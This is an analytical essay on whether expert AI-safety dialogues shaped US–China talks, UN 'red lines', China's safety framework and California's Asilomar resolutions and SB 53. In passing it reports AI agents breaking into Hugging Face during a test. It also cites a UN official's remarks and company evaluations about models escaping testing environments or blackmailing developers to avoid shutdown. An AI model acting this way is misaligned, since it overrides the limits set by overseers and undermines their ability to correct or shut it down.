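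The organisers can also reply that the commission is only one of several forums. ITU's *Strategic Overview* presents it as a complement to the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states and to civil society. The commission also cannot make rules. Its stated purpose is to find "practical pathways" to trust and innovation.

Wider representation would probably change what such meetings discuss. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its Global Dialogue. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Acting on different democratic complaints could therefore have opposite effects. Including more governments might reduce attention to safety, while including more civil society groups might increase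 it, although "safety" in those submissions may cover much besides catastrophe.

A seat is also worth little in a body without power. The commission is modeled on a broadband commission that made more than seventy policy recommendations over 15 years. Munga notes that the broadband commission has not met its target of getting everyone online, and that only 36 percent of people in Africa use the internet.

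Organisers of US–China dialogues answer more simply that they need the countries that build the technology. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to UN figures cited by Brookings. That is a good reason to hold a small meeting about how to verify each other's training runs, but not to let two countries decide how much risk everybody else should accept. Chatham House thought scientists could make global talks more inclusive, noting that 30 countries had contributed to the interim version of Bengio's safety report. But it conceded that a handful of states, companies and "technology thought leaders" still dominated high-level gatherings.

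### Why knowing more does not confer authority

Suppose a dialogue fixed all of this, with open funding and a broad guest list, and its members really did understand AI risk better than anyone else. The philosopher David Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, explains why they still would not be entitled to set policy. Estlund separates three claims:

- There are better and worse answers to political questions, whatever a vote decides.
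- Some people know these answers better than others do.
- Those who know better should therefore have authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. To anyone who argues that expertise justifies power, Estlund replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but that knowledge doesn't give the doctor a right to perform it without consent.

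The argument holds that the justification for using political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. Estlund adds that a well-qualified group may share biases that nobody has identified, which could cancel out the benefit of its knowledge. AI researchers are a plausible example, since people who choose to spend their careers on a technology may be inclined to think it will transform the world. Inviting more of them won't correct for this.

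Estlund accepts a role for experts. In his theory, democratic decisions have authority partly because democratic procedures tend to produce good results, and experts can improve those results. Political scientists make a related distinction between input legitimacy, which a decision has because those affected had a say, and output legitimacy, which it has because it works. Defenders of expert dialogues rely mainly on output legitimacy, which is hard to demonstrate to the public when success means a disaster never happens.

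Expert dialogues can advise governments but cannot bind them, so Estlund's objection does not apply to IDAIS's statements themselves. It does apply to the Venice request for expert approval of the most capable models, because granting it would give advisers a veto.

Advice can also have power that nobody formally gave it. In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), the science and technology scholar Sheila Jasanoff argued that formal methods of predicting risk concentrate on what analysts can measure. Because the results look neutral, they can close off political debate about everything else. She wanted policymakers to ask how experts had framed a problem, who was most vulnerable, who would gain and lose, and what people could learn from past failures.

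The London statement gives totals for the money and lives at stake, but not a breakdown of who would bear the losses. Its plan to give vetted defenders early access to new models is technically sensible, but someone has to decide whose hospitals and banks get protection first, and computer scientists have no special knowledge of what is fair.

### Aims for citizens and means for experts

In *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2012) proposes reconciling expertise with democracy by having citizens choose a society's aims while experts help work out how to achieve them. Citizens might decide, for instance, that no company should release a model that makes mass murder easier, and biologists would then design tests for that risk.

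Expert dialogue works well once everyone knows which risk they are discussing, but less well when the experts have also chosen the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official can fund only one of two programmes. The first would prevent 20,000 wrongful refusals of welfare benefits. The second would cut the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 people from 2% to 1%, which saves 1,000 lives on average. Experts can estimate these figures, but their expertise does not settle how many refusals matter as much as one death, or how cautious to be when the 2% is little more than a guess.

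Suppose the experts have studied only the attack. The official then has a figure for only one of the two programmes and can easily treat the missing figure as zero. The choice of what to study has favoured one harm, though nobody has asked citizens to rank the two.

The experts' wording can hide similar choices, as "unduly" does in the Beijing red line on power seeking. An engineer can measure how much access to money or computers a system has gained, but whether that amount is undue depends on what people will tolerate.

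Still, citizens cannot set aims for dangers they have never heard of. Researchers were worrying about loss of control long before most officials had considered it, and barring experts from raising new risks would make everyone less safe. The critics argue that others must also be able to put items on the agenda, whether through parliaments, unions or citizens' assemblies, early enough to change the priorities.

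In practice, the aims of AI policy and the means of achieving them would have to develop together. Experts could report what might go wrong and for whom, and elected representatives could decide how much of that risk to accept before the experts designed the tests. Drug regulation already works roughly like this. Specialists approve individual medicines under a law that a legislature wrote and can change. The Venice proposal has no equivalent step. A developer's safety case would have to convince only "the scientific community", so scientists would decide how much risk is acceptable.

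## Did unofficial US–China talks change official ones?

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is probably the unofficial AI dialogue with the best claim to have influenced the US and Chinese governments. Its participants agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle. The head of the American team later said the group was proud of it.

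### How Brookings and Tsinghua talk about war

Tsinghua held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, about a dialogue on AI and national security, as the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, recalled in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, said its founders feared that the two countries would build military AI without talking about it, misread each other and end up in a conflict neither wanted. They started with two countries because they thought nuclear norms had begun between the two Cold War superpowers and then spread.

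The money came from the Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, and from the Berggruen Institute, IDAIS's partner in Venice. The teams met in third countries, or by video during the pandemic. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026.

The participants published nothing for the first few years, but before the early rounds each team wrote memos explaining how it understood a topic. Meserole thought the most useful memos were about how AI systems fail. If American planners believe the Chinese don't know how unreliable a system is, they will expect China to deploy it anyway, and may rush to deploy their own. A memo showing that Chinese experts understand the failures weakens the case for rushing, though the experts who write such memos rarely decide what an army deploys.

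The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, said that one of the first combined AI with nuclear weapons, and that participants turned out to be ready to discuss it. In later games, Americans and Chinese sat on the same team and worked through accidents, such as an AI error that threatened to escalate a conventional war. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident, which gave players less reason to defend their own government. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, which showed each what the other feared most.

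The best-known product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. The first six entries the teams discussed included "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". According to Brookings, the teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than trying to agree on one definition for each term. This is less ambitious than a common definition but probably more useful to a negotiator, who needs to know what the other side will mean by a word. This approach works only where both governments have published definitions, and Schneider said in January 2025 that the group was still waiting for China to match the military AI policies that the United States had made public.

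The participants also disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. In January 2025, the Chinese team was more sceptical that it would arrive soon. Lu Chuanying, one of its members, doubted that the current technical path would lead to AGI at all, although Xiao said that Chinese experts were fiercely divided. Schneider thought the more important question was when leaders would *believe* a system was good enough to trust with strategic decisions. An official could learn more from this exchange than from a text listing only points of agreement.

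In June 2026 CISS published Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, five essays that draw on the dialogue and cover safety cooperation, AGI, military uses and disinformation. All the contributors are Chinese, so the essays show what the Chinese team took from the 14 rounds but not what the Americans accepted.

### Why the Geneva talks failed

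Biden and Xi endorsed an official AI dialogue in November 2023. Shortly before it began, the Brookings organisers published suggestions for its agenda: unintended military escalation, AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids, the risk that AI helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, and deepfakes. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round under Biden.

Ryan Hass, a member of the American team who had worked on China policy in government, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in the July 2026 Brookings podcast. He blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which had left the two sides with different ideas of what was on the agenda and what they could achieve.

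*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) puts more emphasis on who attended. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risk to politics and trade. This contrast between the delegations may be slightly overstated, since Chhabra and Center were policy officials themselves. Still, the governments' statements afterwards suggest that they came to discuss different things. The American statement mentioned concern about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese statement objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

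Sun Chenghao of CISS later described the meeting more favorably, as a "cautious but meaningful step" that made AI a regular subject for the two governments. The claim that AI became a regular subject is hard to reconcile with the two years of silence that followed.

The explanations of Hass and of MacCarthy and Schonander are compatible, because governments that disagree about the purpose of a meeting will naturally send different people to it. Both cast some doubt on the idea that track 2 talks help prepare official ones. By May 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years and knew each other's concerns well. One would expect such a group to help produce at least an agenda that both governments understood, and the organisers had even published a draft of one. The experts' good working relationship does not seem to have carried over to the officials.

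### Testing the nuclear claim

Political scientists use process tracing to test a causal claim by checking each step between the supposed cause and the result. In this case, participants in the unofficial talks would have had to agree on human control before the presidents did, pass the idea to officials, and affect what those officials then did.

The evidence supports the first step. The Brookings article published before the Geneva talks listed the understanding that humans must make, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed that principle in Lima, Peru, about six months later.

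Forrest made a stronger claim at the January 2025 event, saying that progress on human control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". The dates don't support this very well, because the participants had reached their understanding months before the glossary came out. Its first six terms were also about weapons and autonomy in general.

The American government also did not need the dialogue to get the idea. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended that the United States publicly commit to human control of nuclear launches and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, and Britain and France made a similar pledge that year. On 2 May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean,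 publicly invited China and Russia to do the same.

Colin Kahl, who led the American team at the time of the Lima statement, had been the Pentagon's head of policy when the 2022 review came out. Some of the influence may therefore have gone from the government to the dialogue, with Kahl bringing in the government's position.

China's agreement is the part that needs explaining, and the dialogue could well have contributed to it. Fu Ying and other members of the Chinese team knew officials and had spent years hearing from Americans what the principle would and would not involve. If they told Beijing that it was not a trap, that would have helped. But official channels could have provided the same reassurance. American and Chinese arms control officials had met in Washington in November 2023, the Geneva talks followed, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's foreign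 minister, Wang Yi, several times. The White House's summary of the Lima meeting referred to the governments' own dialogue on AI and did not mention an unofficial one.

Kahl was more careful than Forrest, saying that agreement on human control had "come to light" in the dialogue and that the presidents had later endorsed the principle. That is true whether or not the dialogue influenced the presidents. But Kahl led a delegation and Forrest paid for the meetings, so both had reason to see a connection. An account from a Chinese negotiator who had used the participants' work would be much better evidence.

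MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the Lima statement was not a formal agreement, and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the governments had negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each already preferred.

The statement also covers only the final decision. Qi Haotian, writing in the CISS collection, argued that the problem goes well beyond "controlling the button", because armies are building AI into many parts of the systems that inform commanders. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and recommended a response, a president with six minutes to decide would still control the launch, as the statement requires, but could be acting on the system's mistake. Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, and wanted the two countries to examine each stage of decision-making for risks. Sun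 also suggested asking other nuclear powers to adopt the Lima principle, and using track 2 talks to work out whether it could cover other strategic weapons.

The participants probably made it somewhat easier for China to accept a principle that Washington was already promoting. The public evidence doesn't support a larger claim.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Official interest continued after Donald Trump returned to office. Sun notes that after the two presidents met in Busan in 2025, both governments said they would seek to cooperate on AI. But they held no AI talks, and the next real progress came when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

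The result on AI was easy to miss at first. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, advertised deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of setting up "a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed only on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert reactions, referred in its introduction to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. That description was fair, because the governments had agreed to talk but had not yet settled which topics to discuss.

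The September reports also seem contradictory unless they are read in date order. On 3 September, Xiao could still write that the last official AI dialogue was the one in Geneva. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). China's state news agency said only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI". The next day, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

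On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during those trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi was in Washington that week. By 26 September, both governments had announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Although the dialogue sounded new, they referred to the "next" exchange because the first had taken place during the trade talks.

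The US and Chinese announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) did not quite match. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November", while the Chinese version said an "AI Dialogue" would meet "in November". The governments were using different names for the technology two years after the unofficial teams published their glossary.

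The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but its design is unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what either government should do after an alert. These gaps would matter if, for example, a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital network during a test. Beijing would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report and how much to reveal about the model, and Washington would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

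### The round planned for November

It is unclear whether the November round took place. When a reporter asked on 8 October about its date and whether senior officials would attend, China's foreign ministry referred the question to "the competent authorities", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* On 11 November, Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) said in its headline that a new round had started, but the article did not describe a meeting. It reported a speech in which Bessent said that, at Trump's direction, the United States had begun work on a new round.

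On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date for the next dialogue. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The presidents' conversation was different from the working session described in the September agreement. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. Officials may have met without publicity in the last days of the month, or the round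 may have been delayed.

The official talks at least had an agenda. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said both countries wanted to move on to specific problems. The post listed three: a common way to classify AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a role for more countries. The open questions on reporting were which incidents a government must disclose, how quickly, and what should happen if it fails to. The common classification resembles the glossary work, so the unofficial teams may have helped shape the agenda. But the account had also spoken to core participants in US–China track 2 talks, so the teams may only have influenced how the post described the agenda.

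### What former officials expected

The former US officials whom Kimmel surveyed were less hopeful about official talks than the people from track 2 and AI safety work.

With so few respondents, no single rating means much. If four out of seven randomly chosen former officials expected progress on some topic, the true share among all such officials could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

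The gap between the two groups could mean that people in track 2 are too hopeful, perhaps because those who think talking is pointless don't spend years doing it. It could also mean that former officials give too much weight to the failures they lived through. What happened in Geneva supports the officials' view, while the incident channel gives slight support to the optimists' view. Xiao, who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue since it began, wrote that the main obstacles to progress in official talks were political rather than technical, which would mean that the former officials were judging the harder part of the problem.

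### Alarm over Mythos

MacCarthy and Schonander do not mention track 2 when they explain why Washington resumed talks with Beijing. They call an announcement by the American company Anthropic on 7 April 2026 the "turning point" for restarting the talks. Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue about five weeks later.

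The timing fits this explanation much better than it fits track 2 influence. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting since 2019 and held three more rounds between January 2025 and June 2026, so their work cannot by itself explain why the governments moved in May 2026. Bessent said the purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which also fits a worry about hacking tools, whereas the Brookings dialogue had mainly been about military uses of AI by the two countries.

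Mythos gave China a reason to talk as well. Anthropic shared the model with organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials therefore knew that an American company could find holes in widely used software and that Chinese organisations would not be among the first to hear about them.

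The Mythos explanation also has weaknesses. MacCarthy and Schonander do not quote any official saying the model changed the administration's mind, and the Busan statement shows that both governments were open to cooperation before the model existed. Presidents planning several meetings in one year also need something to announce. Hass noted in July that agreeing to a dialogue in May had created an expectation of progress by September.

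The incident channel is the strongest sign that experts supplied some of the content. Xiao called for better communication about major AI incidents in an essay written before the May summit. In the article of 3 September, Xiao proposed "designated AI emergency contact points", and 17 days later Bessent announced the American proposal. But that proposal came from the Americans, who had other reasons to think of it. Hotlines between rivals date from the Cold War, the analyst Paul Triolo had also suggested a crisis mechanism, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Xiao cited that incident as evidence that the governments needed to talk.

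The officials followed expert advice selectively. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted technical specialists to exchange methods for testing models, in a forum separate from arguments about chips. The governments did keep export controls out of the September discussion, but they held their first exchange inside trade talks led by a treasury secretary and a vice premier. In Haas's theory, shocks and experts can both influence policy, since a shock can send officials looking for ideas that experts have already prepared. On the evidence so far, alarm over Mythos better explains why the talks resumed, and track 2 participants can claim credit for, at most, some of the ideas that officials then found.

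## Did expert statements change laws and policies?

Laws and resolutions leave better written records than talks between presidents, so it is easier to check whether officials acted on what experts had asked for. A researcher can compare drafts, read committee analyses and see which lobbyists objected to which clause.

Convincing evidence of influence would meet four conditions:

- Experts made the request before the officials or legislators did.
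- Someone documented how it reached them, for example through a briefing, a citation or a shared author.
- The policy matches the request in specific wording or content.
- No simpler explanation, such as an earlier bill or a recent accident, accounts for the policy equally well.

When a law or policy matches an expert statement, the match is stronger evidence of influence if the statement asked for something unusual. Many people want AI to be safe, so a minister could promise safe AI without having read anything by IDAIS. But few people besides the Beijing signatories wanted to make a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI rules, so a law with that clause would be strong evidence that someone had used their statement.

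The test will miss some real influence, because a scientist can persuade an official in a private conversation that no document cites. If a case fails the test, influence is unproven but not ruled out.

### How far "red lines" spread

Chinese government officials attended the March 2024 meeting where IDAIS drew up its five red lines. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* described their presence as a sign of tacit official endorsement. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, said the list could help governments agree on red lines of their own. It also said that the Chinese companies whose staff had signed were not committing to any concrete measure.

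Later groups kept the phrase but changed the list. In The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a 2025 workshop in Athens, the participants' suggestions fall into seven areas. Three overlap with the Beijing list: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The others are manipulation and children's safety, AI control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and human rights. The participants did not fully agree on specific lines.

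In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026 and to set up an independent body to enforce them. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at a high-level UN meeting, according to the French Center for AI Safety (2025). According to Communications of the ACM, policymakers attended an event during the UN General Assembly that month where Bengio gave a keynote and a panel discussed red lines.

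The US government was unlikely to help. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or come under the influence of Chinese companies, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*.

Ten months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made red lines one of four priorities for governing AI (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). IISD (2026) listed the other three as safety, capacity and transparency. His red lines were different from those on the scientists' Beijing list. He said that AI must not strip away dignity or entrench discrimination, and that humans must make the high-stakes decisions in courts, hospitals and policing.

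Guterres also wanted international law to ban lethal autonomous weapons, a ban he had already urged at the Security Council in 2025, according to the United Nations. He came closest to the dialogues' programme when he asked for common ways to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier systems. He traced the UN's mandate to its own advisory body of 2023 and to agreements that member states made in 2024, and did not mention IDAIS.

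The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, came closer to the Beijing list in September 2026. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". Like several of the Beijing lines, this is a limit on what a system can do. Türk also wanted independent verification. But recent events explain his speech at least as well as the dialogues do. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and several companies had published evaluations in which models attempted something like blackmail.

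Civil society groups issued a statement that month on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The Beijing list also covers this, but that is weak evidence that the groups got the idea from Beijing. Experts had asked for strict controls on recursive self-improvement as early as 2017, and AI company employees had raised the closely related danger of automated AI research in July 2026.

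By September 2026, according to The Next Web, only the European Union had written red lines into binding law. The EU's AI Act bans practices including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. EU negotiators had settled the act's main terms in December 2023, three months before the Beijing meeting, so the bans cannot have come from the meeting's list. The bans also apply to uses of AI rather than to the capabilities of AI systems.

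The dialogues probably helped make "red lines" a familiar phrase, since Bengio promoted it in Beijing and at the UN. But UN officials mostly gave it their own meaning, and none took up the audits tied to market access. With less than four months left before the Global Call's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it asked for. Trump's opposition in November to global AI rules makes it very unlikely they will reach one in time.

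### Ya-Qin Zhang's claim about China

Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the founders of IDAIS, said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' results as "a critical and credible source of references" when making policies and regulations. His comment appears in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice statement.

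Zhang helped convene meetings that Chinese officials attended, and so is well placed to know. But Zhang is also a founder of the project, with a reason to view it favorably, and did not name a regulation, an official or a document.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a possible example of such influence. A national standards committee published the first version on 9 September 2024, the day after the Venice meeting ended, so the Venice statement came too late to shape it. But the Beijing statement had come out six months earlier, and the two texts have a fair amount in common. The framework warns that future AI might copy itself and seek power, that AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, and that it could automate cyberattacks. These dangers match four of the five Beijing red lines. The framework also recommends registering AI systems above some threshold of computing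 power or reasoning ability, which is close to what the Beijing signatories had requested.

The Beijing meeting's influence is hard to isolate because other Chinese experts were proposing similar things at the same time. On 16 March 2024, five days after the meeting, a group of legal scholars published a proposed national AI law. AI Safety in China reported that it would require developers to register "critical AI systems", including foundation models above an unspecified scale, and test them every year. The proposal has 96 articles and runs to about 50 pages in English, so the scholars must have started work long before the IDAIS scientists met. Their leader, Zhang Linghan, sat on the UN secretary-general's AI advisory body, which was another route by which ideas about AI risk could reach the Chinese government.

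Chinese officials had also heard warnings about extreme risks elsewhere, including at the Bletchley summit, where Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, had represented China. In a speech two weeks after the Beijing meeting, Wu said that AI could threaten humanity's common interests, but he only repeated China's existing positions.

The standards committee revised the framework in September 2025 and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The revision came less than two months after the Shanghai meeting, which produced a statement on deception and loss of control. Two researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which helps to set standards, had signed that statement. The statement could plausibly have influenced the revision, but two months is a short time to change a national framework, and the drafters could have learned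 about loss of control from many other sources.

Even the Chinese signatories did not always repeat the dialogues' requests at home. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Ya-Qin Zhang had both signed statements asking for a third of AI research spending to go to safety. But in March 2024 Zhang Hongjiang told a Chinese audience that the share should be at least 10 or 15%, and Ya-Qin Zhang also supported a minimum. If the Chinese government ever adopts a 10% target, the two scientists' arguments in China should get more credit than the statements they signed with foreigners.

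It would be clear that IDAIS influenced the rules if the drafting papers cited it, a signatory had helped draft them, or an official had described using the statement. Zhang's remark is evidence that someone close to the process believed the dialogues mattered, but it does not identify a rule that they changed.

### California and the Asilomar principles

In January 2017, AI researchers, economists, lawyers, ethicists and philosophers met at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. They agreed on 23 principles for AI. Some are about research culture and funding, others about ethics, and the last five about the longer term. Under Principle 22, AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures".

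California Assembly member Kevin Kiley proposed that the state legislature endorse the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. In Techwire's *Kiley*, he said that legislators had so far considered AI only in narrow ways, although it would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area". The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) announced that the Senate had supported the resolution unanimously. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" for developing AI and for related public policy.

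This case passes the test better than any other. The experts wrote the principles first, the legislators named their source and used the same wording, and no other explanation is needed. But the resolution did not oblige anyone to do anything, which made it easy for legislators to agree with the experts.

The main follow-up to the 2018 resolution was a virtually identical one, which another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced in 2023. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023) noted that the principles were not legally binding and suggested that using them in policy decisions "could help" to protect Californians. It did not mention any law or programme that had come from the 2018 resolution, although a bill analysis would have been a natural place to do so. No organisation had registered support or opposition. The Assembly adopted the text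 by 74 votes to 0, and the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) lists no action after a Senate committee received it nine days later.

### From the California working group to SB 53

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, an AI safety bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, hire outside auditors, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a dangerous model down. Developers would also have faced heavy penalties if a model caused serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

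Newsom then asked three academics to lead a working group: the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's work resulted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025. The report set out principles under the motto "trust but verify", without endorsing any particular bill. Companies would disclose more about their models, and outsiders could check their claims.

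Bommasani and colleagues based their case for disclosure partly on an index that scores 14 major developers on transparency. On average, the developers scored 47% for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing how they reduced those risks, and only 15% for disclosing how people were using their models. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, because companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research and researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued.

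Wiener had already introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the report came out, he added requirements on transparency and incident reporting. The legislature passed the bill in September and Newsom signed it on the 29th. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the report at length and explains which clauses follow from it. Comparing the two texts gives this result:

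| What the working group favoured | What SB 53 requires |
| --- | --- |
| Public information about safety and security practices | Included: developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Public information about testing before release | Included: the same developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Included: developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
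| Whistleblower protection that covers dangers as well as lawbreaking | Partly included: it covers employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Independent assessment by third parties | Not required: developers only disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Not included |
| Information about training data and how people use models | Not included |
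| No thresholds based simply on a developer's size | Not followed: the strictest duties depend on revenue |
| Regular review of the thresholds | Included: a state department makes recommendations every year |

The report clearly influenced the law. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the Office of the Governor of California, says SB 53 "builds on" the group's recommendations. An outside assessment, the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, agrees that the recommendations informed the drafting. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar were a little more reserved, saying the law "moves us towards" their principles.

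But most of what the experts recommended had been proposed before. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that their recommendations "mostly mirrored" the policies Newsom had just vetoed, apart from legal liability. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, had included safety protocols, outside audits and whistleblower protection. The working group gave Newsom the scientific basis he had demanded, which made it easier for him to accept these ideas.

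Newsom may have signed simply because the new bill was much weaker. It created no new liability for AI harms, and Anthropic endorsed it. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but so does SB 53, which suggests that this was not his main reason for vetoing SB 1047. The public record does not show whether he would have signed the same bill without the report.

### What the lobbyists removed

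By early September 2025, legislators had cut SB 53 in several ways. The committee wrote that they did so "to address opposition concerns":

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million.
- They reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds a danger is not covered.
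- They let developers keep risk assessments of models for internal use out of public view, and send the state confidential summaries instead.

Losing the audits did the most damage to the working group's "trust but verify" design, because it removed most of the verification. If a company publicly promised to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skipped the test, an auditor would have had a good chance of noticing under the earlier draft, whereas under the law the state will probably find out only if an employee speaks up. Some of the other cuts did not contradict the experts. Bommasani and colleagues had described covering contractors as a trade-off between accountability and cost, and had recommended starting with a narrow definition of reportable incidents.

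Transformer reported that opponents of SB 53 argued against it mostly in Wiener's office, and complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill partly meets this request by letting the state accept federal rules that are at least as strict. Also in August, Meta launched a political fund, as did a group whose backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Industry Insider named Meta and OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents.

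Both companies sounded much friendlier to the law after Newsom signed it. Meta called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. OpenAI was pleased that it moved towards harmony with federal rules. But trade groups that count some of these companies as members had asked Newsom to veto it, as Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53* reported.

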